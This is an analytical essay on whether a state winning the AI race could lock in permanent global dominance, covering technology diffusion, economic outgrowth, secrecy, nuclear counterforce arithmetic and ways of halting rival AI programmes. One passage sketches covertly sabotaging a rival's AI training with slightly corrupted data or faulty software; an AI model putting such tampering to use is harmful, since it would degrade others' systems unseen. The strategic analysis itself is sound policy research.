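Some sceptics think the contest over models matters less than how countries use them. Anthropic had claimed that a government could field a new military capability within weeks of getting a new model. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, responded to this claim in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. Ding studied more than ten general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, and found that they took decades to spread through economies and armies. Electricity changed armies mainly through communications, transport and logistics, rather than through eye-catching weapons.

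Ding sees early signs that AI will also spread slowly. Three OpenAI engineers who built a product without writing any code by hand spent every Friday for a time cleaning up poor AI output, and they had to change their own jobs to designing and supervising the work of machines. A whole army would find such changes much harder. Ding also says that China is worse at adoption than the United States. Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate, and he finds that China shares technology, facilities and staff between civilian and military work less efficiently.

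Michael Horowitz applied similar reasoning to weapons in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), arguing that an innovation does little for a state that cannot pay for it or reorganise its forces to use it. In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and Mitre count at least five separate AI races, including one in innovation and another in adoption by national security organisations. Kahl expects an "asymmetric" bipolar world, in which the United States leads in the most advanced models while China spreads cheaper ones abroad and builds AI into machines and factories.

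If adoption takes decades, a lead of months cannot produce global lock-in. If the leader's army takes ten years to change and a follower is six months behind, the follower could copy twenty successive rounds of progress before the change is complete. To lock in its lead, the leader would need to slow its followers enormously or speed up its own adoption.

Ding's history is weaker evidence about powerful AI than about earlier inventions because powerful AI, unlike electricity, might be able to plan its own adoption. Millions of expert-level AI workers might redesign supply lines, write the software and train the soldiers. One reader objected that Ding barely considered recursive self-improvement. He does mention it, but three engineers' difficulties with current AI are weak evidence about far more capable systems.

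How long adoption takes probably also depends on the weapon. Software can spread in days. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese laboratory had been first to build a model like its Claude Mythos Preview, which finds and combines software vulnerabilities, the Chinese government could have used it against American infrastructure before anyone else had an equivalent. Ding doubts that AI will help attackers more than defenders, but he grants that Chinese rules on reporting vulnerabilities, though ambiguous, lend some support to Anthropic's claim about first access. A lead of a few months could therefore be decisive in cyberattack but make almost no difference in shipbuilding. An autocracy would need physical forces to control other countries, and it could not produce those as fast as software.

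### Could one country outgrow the rest?

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) describes how a country's lead might become overwhelming without it attacking anyone. When two economies grow exponentially at the same rate, the ratio between them stays constant. But once AI and robots can do nearly all work, a country could invest its output in more of them, which would produce more output, and growth might keep accelerating. Forethought illustrates this with Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is a country's starting output and k is a constant. In this model the growth rate is kY, so an economy twice the size of another grows twice as fast, and the larger country eventually produces over 99 per cent of world output. Forethought concedes that most economists do not expect AI to accelerate growth significantly.

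If several countries trade freely, they grow as a single bloc, so a country could outgrow the rest only if it began with more than half of world output. The United States has about a quarter, but together with its allies it already has more than half. A victorious China would therefore have to pass half of world output while its rivals still lacked comparable AI, or persuade enough of them to join its bloc. Forethought thinks a leader might manage this, since Britain's share of world output grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution.

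A leader that cut itself off from trade would lose access to foreign chipmaking equipment and other goods it could not yet make. Forethought suggests that the leader's output might temporarily fall to a third of its previous level, but would soon recover if the economy then doubled at least once a year. The leader could also cut off trade gradually, so that its output never fell.

Forethought finds diffusion the most convincing objection to the idea that the leading country could outgrow the rest of the world. An abundance of AI thinkers is most valuable when combined with factories, machines, raw materials and workers, most of which are outside any one country. American AI systems might teach German workers to build robots in German factories, and those robots would then build the next generation there. The leader could ban selling AI services abroad, but it would give up enormous revenues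 and might lose customers to a rival's AI. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the world, but only with a large, coordinated effort to block diffusion.

The argument was mainly about the United States, where competing companies and liberal values would make it harder to block the trades that spread technology. Forethought thinks a small group that had seized power there, with obedient AI running the government, could block them. An established autocracy would already have some of that control. But Ding's findings on China suggest that central control does not guarantee efficient coordination.

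Even an economy that had outgrown the rest would eventually reach the limits of technology, and then the others would catch up. Forethought suggests that the leader could prevent this by taking resources nobody yet owns. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth. If a country produced 90 per cent of world output when the rest of that energy could be harnessed, and claimed the same share of the solar system, it would keep that share after its technological lead had gone. This is the clearest account of how a temporary technological lead could give a country a permanent advantage. It is also the most speculative, and Forethought deliberately sets aside the possibility that other countries would use force to stop the leader.

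### Would a closed leader leak less?

The measured lags come from a world where the leaders are American companies that sell their models to the public. OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model included a graph showing how performance rose with the computing power spent on each answer, and Forethought believes the graph alone made such systems much easier to reproduce. The cycle SemiAnalysis describes also begins when the leader releases its model to users at scale.

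An autocracy could keep its best models inside the state and bar researchers from publishing or moving abroad. If rivals could not query the models, they could not distill them and would have to rely on espionage and their own research. Chinese companies give many models away today, but this is weak evidence that they would do so if they were ahead, because open weights help companies that are behind win users. Anthropic reports that Chinese laboratories are already starting to keep their best models to themselves.

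A leader that kept its AI secret would lose foreign customers, whose money pays for more compute. Cunningham and colleagues model such revenue as a separate feedback loop, so selling nothing abroad would weaken one source of the leader's growth. It could still sell older AI models and keep the newest for its army and its AI researchers, but rivals could learn from the older ones.

Nobody has measured how much of the followers' progress comes from copying, so it is hard to say how much an autocracy would gain from secrecy. Anthropic says Chinese laboratories have kept up through their talent, distillation and loopholes in the export controls. If copying matters as much as Anthropic claims, a secretive autocracy would keep far more of its lead than American companies keep now. Ding lists the reliance on distillation among Anthropic's unfounded assumptions, but in his reply he discusses the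 company's broad language and its own record on copyright, and doesn't estimate how much distillation contributes. If American companies fell behind, they would also be better equipped than Chinese laboratories are today. They would have most of the world's compute, at least at first, and could repeat much of the research without seeing the leader's results.

The United States kept the design of the atomic bomb secret, but the Soviet Union, with help from spies, tested its own four years after the first American test. That suggests a country that led in AI and kept its work secret would eventually lose its monopoly. But if AI capability doubled every four months, the leader's AI would be about 4,000 times as capable as that of a follower four years behind.

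## Could the winner overcome nuclear deterrence?

An autocracy whose AI was thousands of times as capable as its rivals' would still face their nuclear weapons. A rival with second-strike capability could retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first attack, so trying to disarm it would be suicidal, however good the attacker's drones and factories were. Katzke and Futerman (2024) therefore argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage only if it could undermine nuclear deterrents.

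Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, examined in *Foreign Affairs* whether AI could let a country overcome nuclear deterrence. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, they describe three routes. The attacker could destroy all of its rival's nuclear weapons in what strategists call a "splendid first strike", disable the networks that carry the order to retaliate, or build missile defences good enough to stop whatever the rival launched.

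### Why destroying most of the weapons is not enough

The political scientist Daryl Press explains that nuclear weapons are small enough to hide, and each is so destructive that missing even a few could be catastrophic. If an attacker has an independent probability p of destroying each of n weapons, n(1 − p) survive on average, and the chance that none survives is pⁿ. The table applies this to an arsenal of 100.

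| Chance of destroying each weapon | Average number of survivors | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | about 1 in 38,000 |
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% |

An attacker with a 95 per cent chance of destroying each weapon will almost certainly suffer retaliation. To have a 90 per cent chance of avoiding retaliation, it needs about a 99.9 per cent chance of destroying each weapon.

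Experts disagree about how many nuclear weapons must survive a first strike to deter one. According to Press (2023), in *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, optimists think a small chance of losing a couple of cities would deter almost any rational leader. Pessimists reply that deterrence has to work on the most aggressive enemy in the worst crisis, and nearly all nuclear-armed states have designed their own forces on that assumption. American policy has long assumed that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty, so a strike that left a few enemy weapons intact might still be worth planning for.

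The pessimists' worry is more serious if victory would be permanent. A ruler who believed that one strike would settle the world's future in his favour would have more to gain than any Cold War leader had, and might accept losses that Cold War leaders would not.

### Silos

Missile silos are the easiest part of an arsenal to attack because they cannot move and rivals know where they are. Concrete and steel used to protect them well, since few missiles landed close enough to do much harm. In *The New Era of Counterforce*, Lieber and Press (2017) argued that technology was making it harder for states to protect and hide their weapons from counterforce attacks, which target weapons rather than cities. Their summary of the article for the Belfer Center, *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, put the chance of a warhead from an American submarine destroying a hardened silo at about 9 per cent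 in 1985 and about 90 per cent by 2017.

Better accuracy also lets planners aim more warheads at each silo. They used to stop at two because the explosion of one warhead could wreck the next, but Press says three or more are now practical. If each of three warheads has an independent 90 per cent chance of success, a silo has a one in 1,000 chance of surviving, and an attack on 200 silos has an 82 per cent chance of destroying them all.

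More accurate missiles can destroy the same targets with smaller warheads. The destructive radius of a nuclear explosion grows with the cube root of its yield, so a missile that lands twice as close to its target needs only an eighth of the yield. Smaller warheads that explode in the air produce little fallout. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) estimates that a disarming strike might therefore kill tens of thousands of people rather than millions, which would weaken one of the moral restraints on ordering it.

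However, the country under attack might launch its missiles before the warheads reached its silos. A land-based missile takes about half an hour to fly between the United States and Russia or China, and many nuclear states plan to launch on warning, before the first explosion. Pimpale answers that submarines could fire missiles on low paths that cover 2,000 kilometres in ten minutes.

Lieber and Press wrote mainly about what the United States could do to others. The claim of permanent defeat depends on an autocracy being able to disarm the United States, which is harder. China has about 620 warheads, according to *بكين تدق ناقوس الخطر.. «خوارزميات» واشنطن تزلزل الردع النووي* in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan. The United States keeps about 400 missiles in silos, and targeting each with two warheads would take 800, more than China has. China may have around 1,000 by 2030, and AI-run factories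 might add more, or build conventional weapons accurate enough to destroy the silos.

### Submarines and mobile launchers

The United States, Britain and France have no mobile nuclear missile launchers on land, and Britain keeps all its nuclear weapons on submarines. An autocracy's ability to disarm these democracies would therefore depend mainly on whether it could find and destroy their submarines at sea.

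Seawater blocks radar almost completely, so navies listen for submarines instead. Only low-frequency sound travels long distances underwater. The ocean distorts it, and commercial shipping keeps adding to the background noise. The search area covers tens of millions of square miles, and nuclear submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other.

AI might find submarines by combining clues that are too faint to use separately: sonar readings, the disturbance a steel hull makes in the Earth's magnetic field, and slight surface wakes that radar satellites can detect. Pimpale would add satellites that scan the sea with lasers, which at some frequencies can detect even a stationary submarine within 200 metres of the surface, but only in clear weather. He concedes that satellites would reveal positions only temporarily, and that underwater drones would have to track the submarines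 continuously.

Most drones that could track submarines cannot yet stay at sea for long or communicate over long distances without revealing their position. The attacker would also need a huge number of them, including some in waters where the defender could sabotage them. Defenders can also jam sensors or create false targets by playing submarine recordings through underwater loudspeakers. Winter-Levy cites an analysis by Tom Stefanick, who expects ballistic-missile submarines to remain reliable for at least another 20 years. A single submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, so the attack would fail if the attacker lost track of even one submarine.

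A navy can fail to keep its submarines hidden, as the Soviet navy did for part of the Cold War. The United States was good at tracking Soviet submarines between the 1960s and the 1980s, and Lieber and Press say that in some periods it trailed every one that was deployed. But Soviet submarines were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters, such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, to reach the open ocean. American submarines reach it directly from two coasts. A Chinese navy would therefore find American submarines harder to track than the United States found Soviet ones.

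To rule the whole world, the winner would also have to disarm rival autocracies. China and Russia carry some of their missiles on large trucks, which they hide in tunnels and under bridges and move at night or under cloud. AI is well suited to finding these trucks because it is good at recognizing patterns, and satellites and intercepted signals already supply more data than human analysts can read.

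A missile-launching truck that drives at speed v for a time t after the last sighting could be anywhere in a circle of area π(vt)², if roads let it go in any direction. At 60 kilometres an hour, that is about 310 square kilometres after ten minutes and 2,800 after half an hour. AI helps the seeker by shortening t, but doubling the truck's speed quadruples the area without any AI. Dummy trucks and netting over roads are also cheap. A state that was years behind in AI could therefore still make its launchers much harder to find.

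### Missile defence

Even imperfect defences would help an attacker greatly if its first strike had already destroyed most of the defender's weapons. Suppose again that the strike destroys each of 100 weapons with 95 per cent probability, and that interceptors stop 90 per cent of the rest. Each weapon then has a 0.5 per cent chance of getting through, and the chance that none does rises from 0.6 per cent without interceptors to 61 per cent with them.

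No country can expect to intercept anything like 90 per cent of the missiles in a large attack. Defenders have less than half an hour to track missiles travelling at 20 times the speed of sound and to tell real warheads from decoys, which cost far less than interceptors. Winter-Levy says the United States is discussing a system that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. A state that faced perfect missile defences could still try to deliver its weapons by underwater drone or smuggle them in.

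Pimpale argues that AI could make one side's interceptors cheaper than its rival's missiles. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, the side with the missiles wins a spending race. The defender would win instead if AI cut the price of its interceptors to $100,000 while the rival, without such AI, still paid $1 million per missile. Pimpale thinks AI could make military hardware ten times cheaper to develop and build by the mid-2030s.

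The accounts Pimpale cites suggest a smaller saving than the tenfold fall he forecasts. At two launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, production makes up between 31 and 51 per cent of spending, and the rest goes on research and administration. If AI eliminated the research and administration costs, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. A tenfold fall would also require removing most of the production costs, yet Pimpale says his forecast needs no progress in robotics. He points out that components are expensive partly because manufacturers spread the cost of design and testing over few units. But a country that built tens of thousands of interceptors would spread those costs over many more units even without AI.

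### When one failure disables everything

The arithmetic so far rests on the assumption that each weapon survives or fails independently. That may be wrong, because every weapon needs an order to fire, and one failure of command could stop the whole arsenal from being used. Suppose a cyberattack has a 30 per cent chance of causing such a failure, and that if it doesn't, the strike still has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each of 100 weapons. The average number of usable survivors falls only from 5 to 3.5, but the chance of no retaliation rises from 0.6 per cent to about 30 per cent.

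Shared failures can also ruin the attacker. Suppose its sensors have a 95 per cent chance of seeing through every decoy and a 5 per cent chance of being fooled by all of them. Five weapons still survive on average, but the attacker now either destroys all 100 or faces retaliation from all 100.

Amodei's reply to people who trust nuclear deterrence is largely about command systems. He suggests that powerful AI might manipulate the people who operate nuclear weapons or hack the satellites that detect launches, as well as find submarines. Hacking the satellites could stop a rival from launching on warning, but the rival's submarines could still retaliate after the attack.

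American nuclear command consists of more than 150 separate systems, and some countries' command bunkers lie 700 metres underground, where even a direct nuclear hit might not destroy them. States also prepare for the loss of their leaders. Each British nuclear submarine carries a "letter of last resort" from the prime minister. The commander opens it if he concludes that a nuclear strike has destroyed the country, and it may tell him to retaliate. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", to trigger retaliation automatically if an attack killed the country's leaders.

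An attacker could not test its malware on the real network, because the test might look like the start of a war. It would have to practise on a model built from incomplete knowledge of a closely guarded system. A partly successful attack could be worse than none, because it might push the target to escalate. Several nuclear states have adopted doctrines that demand more of their command systems, according to *NC3 and Crisis Instability*, so it would take less damage to make them escalate.

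Winter-Levy nevertheless considers cyberattack the most plausible route and the hardest to assess. A lead in AI would also help most directly there, because an attacker can break into a network without a fleet of drones or thousands of interceptors.

### Would the defender have time to respond?

Winter-Levy thinks the outcome depends on whether progress in AI turns into a military advantage faster than threatened states adapt. If it does, their arsenals are vulnerable for a time. Rivals would have years of warning about the satellites and interceptors Pimpale describes, because they could watch the leader build them. But they might have no warning of a sudden improvement in how the leader analysed data it already collected.

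China is already preparing for such a breakthrough. Al Bayan reports that the *New York Times* reviewed more than a hundred Chinese studies, in which researchers warn that American AI might find and destroy China's missiles before China could respond. China has put more weapons on submarines and built about 320 silos. Such responses make a surprise attack harder. But states that fear a disarming strike may also let junior officers order a launch, or decide to launch on warning, and both make accidental war more likely.

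Democracies could prepare in the same way. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that the United States should build resilience and the means to counter AI-enabled weapons, whatever course the race takes. Amodei also wants nuclear-armed democracies to strengthen their deterrents, but warns that nobody knows which defences would work against powerful AI.

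A ruler would also have to trust the AI. Lalwani asks whether an American president, told that an AI had located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty, would believe it and then risk the country by acting on it. Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, argues that AI may help hide weapons as well as find them, and that some of the search problems may be too hard for any computer. Winter-Levy is not sure he would make so strong a claim. A ruler whose AI had been right about everything else for years might be more willing to believe it had found the weapons than a president would be today.

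The evidence therefore suggests that a disarming strike on the United States would fail if the attacker's lead lasted only months. That conclusion is much weaker for a secret lead of several years in which the attacker's research kept accelerating, because the United States would not know what to prepare for.

### Subnuclear dominance and strategic monopoly

A state could win every conventional war and still be unable to disarm its main rivals. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls this "subnuclear dominance". Such a state could project power widely and subdue its adversaries without upsetting nuclear deterrence. The paper suggests this dominance might come from weapons such as advanced drones or a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure. It contrasts this with a "strategic monopoly", which overturns the nuclear balance and leaves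 rivals subject to one state's will. That would take something like a "transparent ocean", in which no submarine could hide, or a missile defence that stopped all retaliation.

Aschenbrenner offers the Gulf War as a model of what a lead in superintelligence could do. That war is an example of dominance below the nuclear level. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so the coalition's victory is weak evidence about whether a similar lead would produce a strategic monopoly.

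Only a strategic monopoly is a decisive strategic advantage in Bostrom's sense. Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* defines such an advantage as the ability to disable all other states' nuclear arsenals at once without suffering unacceptable damage. If China could disarm the United States but not Russia or India, it would not have this advantage.

A state with dominant non-nuclear power would also be limited in how much of it it could safely use against a nuclear rival, because heavier attacks would raise the risk of nuclear retaliation. A cyberattack that shut down a country's electricity, water and hospitals for months could kill as many people as a nuclear strike, and the country might well respond with nuclear weapons.

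### Winning by small steps

Amodei also gives a reply to the deterrence objection that does not require finding submarines. He suggests that AI surveillance and propaganda might be enough to take over a country without any clear moment at which a nuclear response would be appropriate. He also worries that an attacker might call a democracy's bluff, since it is unclear whether a government would use nuclear weapons against a drone swarm, even one that might conquer the country.

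Strategists call the gradual approach salami tactics, because the aggressor takes thin slices, none of them worth a war. A hegemon might first supply the AI that runs a rival's banks and hospitals, which no government would answer with a nuclear strike. It could then gain covert access to government networks, help friendly politicians into office and settle trade and border disputes on its own terms. By the time the pattern was obvious, the people with the authority to retaliate might owe their positions to the hegemon.

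Past attempts to pressure nuclear-armed states suggest that economic dominance would not overcome deterrence. Winter-Levy argues that disputes between nuclear powers depend less on the balance of power than on which side cares more and will run the greater risk. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the United States has little leverage over Russia on the issues Russia cares about most. The United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's output, or 99.9 per cent of the three countries' total, and still cannot make it concede on the issues it cares about most. Sanctions, cyberattacks and information campaigns have generally been little more effective. A country that outgrew the rest of the world, as in Forethought's scenario, could therefore hold nearly all the world's wealth and still fail to control a small nuclear state.

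North Korea, however, has had help from China, which trades with it and does not want it to collapse. If China or another autocracy came to dominate the world economy, a state that resisted it might have no such patron.

The risks of small steps also add up. If each step had a 2 per cent chance of setting off a nuclear crisis, fifty steps would carry a 64 per cent chance of at least one crisis. An AI strategist might reduce the risk per step by judging more accurately what a rival would tolerate. But covert access could itself start a crisis. RAND's *Implications for strategic stability of attacks on military AI systems* warns that where conventional and nuclear forces share command networks, an attack on one could accidentally damage the other.

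Nuclear weapons do not deter every use of force. Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from Britain in 1982, and Ukraine more recently smuggled weapons deep into Russia and attacked its airfields. Neither Britain nor Russia responded with nuclear weapons. But both attacks were limited, and neither nuclear power lost its independence.

A better precedent for Amodei's scenario is the end of the Soviet Union. It broke up in 1991 despite having tens of thousands of nuclear warheads, because many of its officials and republics no longer wanted it to continue. Nuclear strikes on other countries would not have saved it. If propaganda and dependence led a democracy's voters and officials to want what a hegemon wanted, the country's missiles would be just as useless. Nobody knows whether AI could do this to a country that knew it was a target and could keep foreign AI out of its networks. The poor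 record of past information campaigns is only weak evidence that it couldn't, because they used much weaker tools.

A rival could try to make its threats harder to dismiss as a bluff. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argue in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that AI could make nuclear threats more effective. An automatic response would not depend on a leader's nerve, but it could also start a war if there were a false alarm or if an enemy fooled the software.

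Global lock-in would also require the hegemon to take any dependent state's nuclear weapons or indefinitely control the people who command them. Otherwise, a later government could use the weapons to break free. This last step would be hard to keep small, because a demand to hand over the weapons would threaten the state's survival, which is when a threat to use them is most believable.

### States without a deterrent

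Schwartz and Horowitz count nine nuclear-armed countries: the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Lieber and Press expect the gap between strong and weak nuclear states to widen. They argue that the strongest should be able to keep forces that survive an attack, while weaker states with small arsenals will struggle to do so. Britain is more exposed than its wealth suggests, because it normally has only one nuclear-armed submarine on patrol. An enemy that could follow that submarine and strike the others in port would need only a few successful attacks to disable Britain's nuclear force.

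More than half of the world's people live in countries without nuclear weapons. Some of these countries, including Japan, South Korea, Australia and most members of NATO, rely on an American promise to defend them. Most countries in Africa and South-East Asia have no such promise. Press notes that it is harder for a country to convince an enemy that it would retaliate for an ally than for itself. An autocracy with subnuclear dominance might defeat an American ally with drones and cyberattacks within days. The United States would then have to decide whether to risk its own cities for a country that had already fallen.

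An autocracy could therefore dominate most countries while the American deterrent remained intact. It would not have achieved global lock-in, because the United States and perhaps several other nuclear powers would still be independent. They could keep developing their own AI and could arm or shelter the regime's opponents.

The states in between could try to build their own nuclear weapons. Japan and South Korea have the industry and expertise, but they would need years to build a force that could survive a first strike. If they waited until an autocracy was clearly winning, they would start when it had the most reason to stop them and the best means of detecting their programs.

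## Could the winner stop rival AI programmes for good?

If independent rivals keep improving their AI, they will eventually catch up unless the winner can keep extending its lead. An autocracy that wanted a permanent lead would therefore have to stop them. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine", which holds that the first state to build superintelligence could make its dominance permanent by shutting down every other AI programme through threats or force.

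One successful attack would not stop rival AI programmes for good. A rival that lost its data centres would still have its scientists and their knowledge, and probably a stronger motive. The winner would have to stop every later attempt too, including those by governments that do not yet exist. Suppose other countries start one serious hidden project a year, and the winner has a 95 per cent chance of catching each. Its chance of catching all of them for fifty years is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8 per cent. To have a 90 per cent chance of catching all of them for a century, it would need about a 99.9 per cent chance of catching each one.

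Those figures somewhat understate the winner's chances, because a project that escapes notice in its first year has not yet succeeded. The winner may find it in the third year, or may have AI so much better that a small foreign programme poses no threat. The relevant figure is the probability that a project restores the balance of power before anyone stops it.

### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from July 1945 until August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb. Some Americans wanted to use this monopoly to stop other countries from building the bomb. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, wrote in early 1946 that if the United States were ruthlessly realistic, it would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to make atomic weapons before that country became a threat. In Britain, the philosopher Bertrand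 Russell suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic weapons.

Groves had already tried to keep uranium from other countries. From 1944 the United States and Britain bought up most of the high-grade ore they knew of, and he thought the Soviet Union might need as long as twenty years to build a bomb. But Soviet geologists and engineers found ore in East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Central Asia, and spies in the Manhattan Project supplied the design of the plutonium bomb.

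Washington also offered an agreement. Under the plan that Bernard Baruch presented to the United Nations in June 1946, an international authority would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activities, from mines to reactors. It would inspect every country, and no government could veto the punishment of a country that cheated. The United States would give up its own bombs only once these controls were working. To Moscow this meant opening its territory and abandoning its programme while the Americans kept their weapons and the knowledge of how to make more. The Soviet Union proposed that everyone ban and destroy the bombs first, and the talks produced no agreement.

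The remaining option was war, but the United States had only 13 bombs in mid-1947 and about 50 a year later. In May 1949 a committee of officers under General Hubert Harmon examined a plan to drop 133 bombs on 70 Soviet cities. They concluded that the attack would reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent, but would neither force a surrender by itself nor stop the Soviet army from advancing into western Europe. American intelligence was also poor. The CIA thought the first Soviet bomb would most likely come in mid-1953, and repeated this in a report dated three weeks after the Soviet test.

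An autocracy with powerful AI might not face all of these obstacles. It might produce weapons much faster and have far better intelligence on its rivals. It might also have fewer scruples about preventive war, which President Truman in 1950 called a weapon of dictators. But its main rivals could retaliate with nuclear weapons, which the Soviet Union could not do in the late 1940s. The United States also considered attacking China's nuclear programme, as Hendrycks and colleagues recall, but held back, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964. In both cases the United States had overwhelming nuclear superiority and still decided that stopping a rival was not worth a war.

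### Denying rivals the chips

Advanced chips are easier to control than uranium because only a few factories can make them, and those factories depend on machines from a single Dutch company, ASML. To deny chips to its rivals, the winner would have to detect new factories, smuggling through third countries and the chips that rivals already own. Crates of chips would be harder to find than factories, which are large.

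China would start at a disadvantage, because the United States and its friends control most of the supply chain. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, as Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) note in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. To cut the democracies off, China would have to capture or destroy Taiwan's factories and prevent anyone from replacing them elsewhere. Capturing or destroying the factories would risk war with the United States. With a less violent embargo, China would lose sales and give its customers a reason to build their own industry.

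Rivals could also keep using the chips they already had. Suppose a fifth of a country's chips fail each year and it cannot replace them, but each year its researchers cut the computing work needed to train the same model by two-thirds. Its training capacity, measured by results, still grows by a factor of 2.4 (0.8 × 3) each year. An embargo would leave this country far behind a leader that kept building data centres, but it would not stop the country from reaching any particular level of capability, such as AI that can design a dangerous weapon.

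### Sabotage

Sabotage needs more detailed intelligence than an embargo does, because the attacker has to know which computers matter and how to reach them. Sabotage costs little money, but an attack that the target discovers usually works only once, because the target then fixes the vulnerability.

Stuxnet, malware that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, damaged uranium-enrichment centrifuges at Natanz in Iran. It changed their speed while showing the operators normal readings. Iran replaced about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges around the beginning of 2010. By 2013 it had installed about 19,000. The attack may have allowed more time for sanctions and negotiations, but it did not stop the programme from growing.

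An attack on an AI project could be harder to notice than one on a centrifuge. Slightly corrupted data or a small fault in the training software might produce a disappointing model, and its developers might blame their own ideas. If the winner's hackers were much better than its rivals' defenders, they might keep this up for years. The rivals could keep clean copies of their models, disconnect their computers from outside networks and repeat important experiments on separate machines, but these precautions would slow their work, which would also help the winner.

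It is unclear whether better AI would help the attacker or the defender more. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) suggests that closer monitoring could make covert sabotage less and less feasible. If the big AI projects also became very resistant to cyberattack, a state that wanted to stop one could threaten it only with missiles.

### Air strikes

The winner could bomb a rival's AI programme knowing only where its data centres are, which is easy to find out while they are huge and draw as much power as a town. Bombing them would risk war, including nuclear retaliation if the rival is a nuclear power. The rival can also bury its data centres, spread them out, defend them or build more.

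Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981 without losing an aircraft. Iraq then put far more people and money into enriching uranium in secret, much of it at sites foreign intelligence services had missed. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who worked from Iraqi sources, argues that the raid turned a drifting effort into a determined weapons programme. Only the 1991 Gulf War and the inspections that followed revealed how far the programme had got. But strikes do not always provoke a second attempt. Israel bombed a reactor in Syria in 2007, and there is no good evidence that Syria tried to replace it before civil war broke out four years later.

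Iran had longer to prepare, and had built its Fordow enrichment plant inside a mountain. Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and American bombers hit Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan nine days later. The strikes destroyed a great deal of equipment. An early American intelligence assessment estimated that they had delayed Iran's nuclear programme by a few months, while the Pentagon later said one to two years. Iran stopped cooperating with international inspectors, and the attackers knew less than before about its most important nuclear material. Five months after the strikes, inspectors still could not verify what had happened to about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which is close to weapons grade.

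Less than nine months after the first campaign, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran retaliated against Gulf states. Its drones hit two Amazon data centres directly, and a nearby explosion damaged a third. The Uptime Institute called this the first confirmed military attack on one of the largest cloud companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*. Amazon warned that its recovery would be "prolonged" (Tuoi Tre News, *Amazon cloud unit's data centers in UAE, Bahrain damaged in drone strikes*, 2026). The outages affected banking and payments, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Fortune*.

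Data centres are therefore easy to disable, at least for a while. But Iran was much weaker than the countries it was fighting. An autocracy that bombed other countries' data centres would have to protect its own, because its whole advantage would depend on them. It also could not expect to eliminate a large programme by hitting a few buildings, just as Iran's attack did not eliminate Amazon's cloud.

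### Inspection

An agreement that allowed inspections would let the winner look inside buildings instead of guessing from outside what they contain. Aschenbrenner, writing about an American victory, wants the United States to offer China a deal once it is clear who will win. China would accept limits on advanced AI, and in return the United States would share the benefits and promise not to interfere in China's affairs. A victorious autocracy could offer its rivals the same deal.

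The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, is the most encouraging precedent for a lasting ban. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Today nine countries have them. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and only one country, North Korea, has joined it and later tested a bomb. Inspections helped, but many members also had American or Soviet protection and decided that they did not need nuclear weapons. Members kept the right to civilian nuclear power, whereas a ban on powerful AI would deny them something useful throughout their economies. The treaty also relies on most members wanting to comply, and they might not want to comply with an AI ban if the inspectors worked for a state they feared.

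Victors have also imposed inspections on countries that did not want them. After the 1991 Gulf War, United Nations inspectors dismantled Iraq's nuclear programme, and American-led investigators later found that Saddam Hussein had never restarted it. So coercive inspection can work for at least twelve years. In Iraq it required a military defeat, sanctions and regular air patrols, and it still did not reassure the countries enforcing it, the United States and Britain, which invaded in 2003 partly because they wrongly believed that Iraq was hiding forbidden weapons programmes.

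Germany after the First World War suggests that victors can, over time, lose the will to enforce disarmament while they still have the means. Allied inspectors oversaw German disarmament until 1927, but the German army secretly tested aircraft and tanks in the Soviet Union. When Hitler announced rearmament in 1935, Britain and France could probably still have stopped him, but did not. An autocracy might have more determination, and AI inspectors would not get tired of the work. But its future rulers would have to keep paying for enforcement and accepting the risk of war.

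Even a voluntary ban may need force behind it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty that permits narrowly targeted air strikes as a last resort. Its drafters want the threat to deter governments that mistake a dangerous project for a beneficial one. They insist that force should stop once the danger has gone. A winner enforcing its own monopoly would have no such stopping point, since any capable rival would threaten that monopoly.

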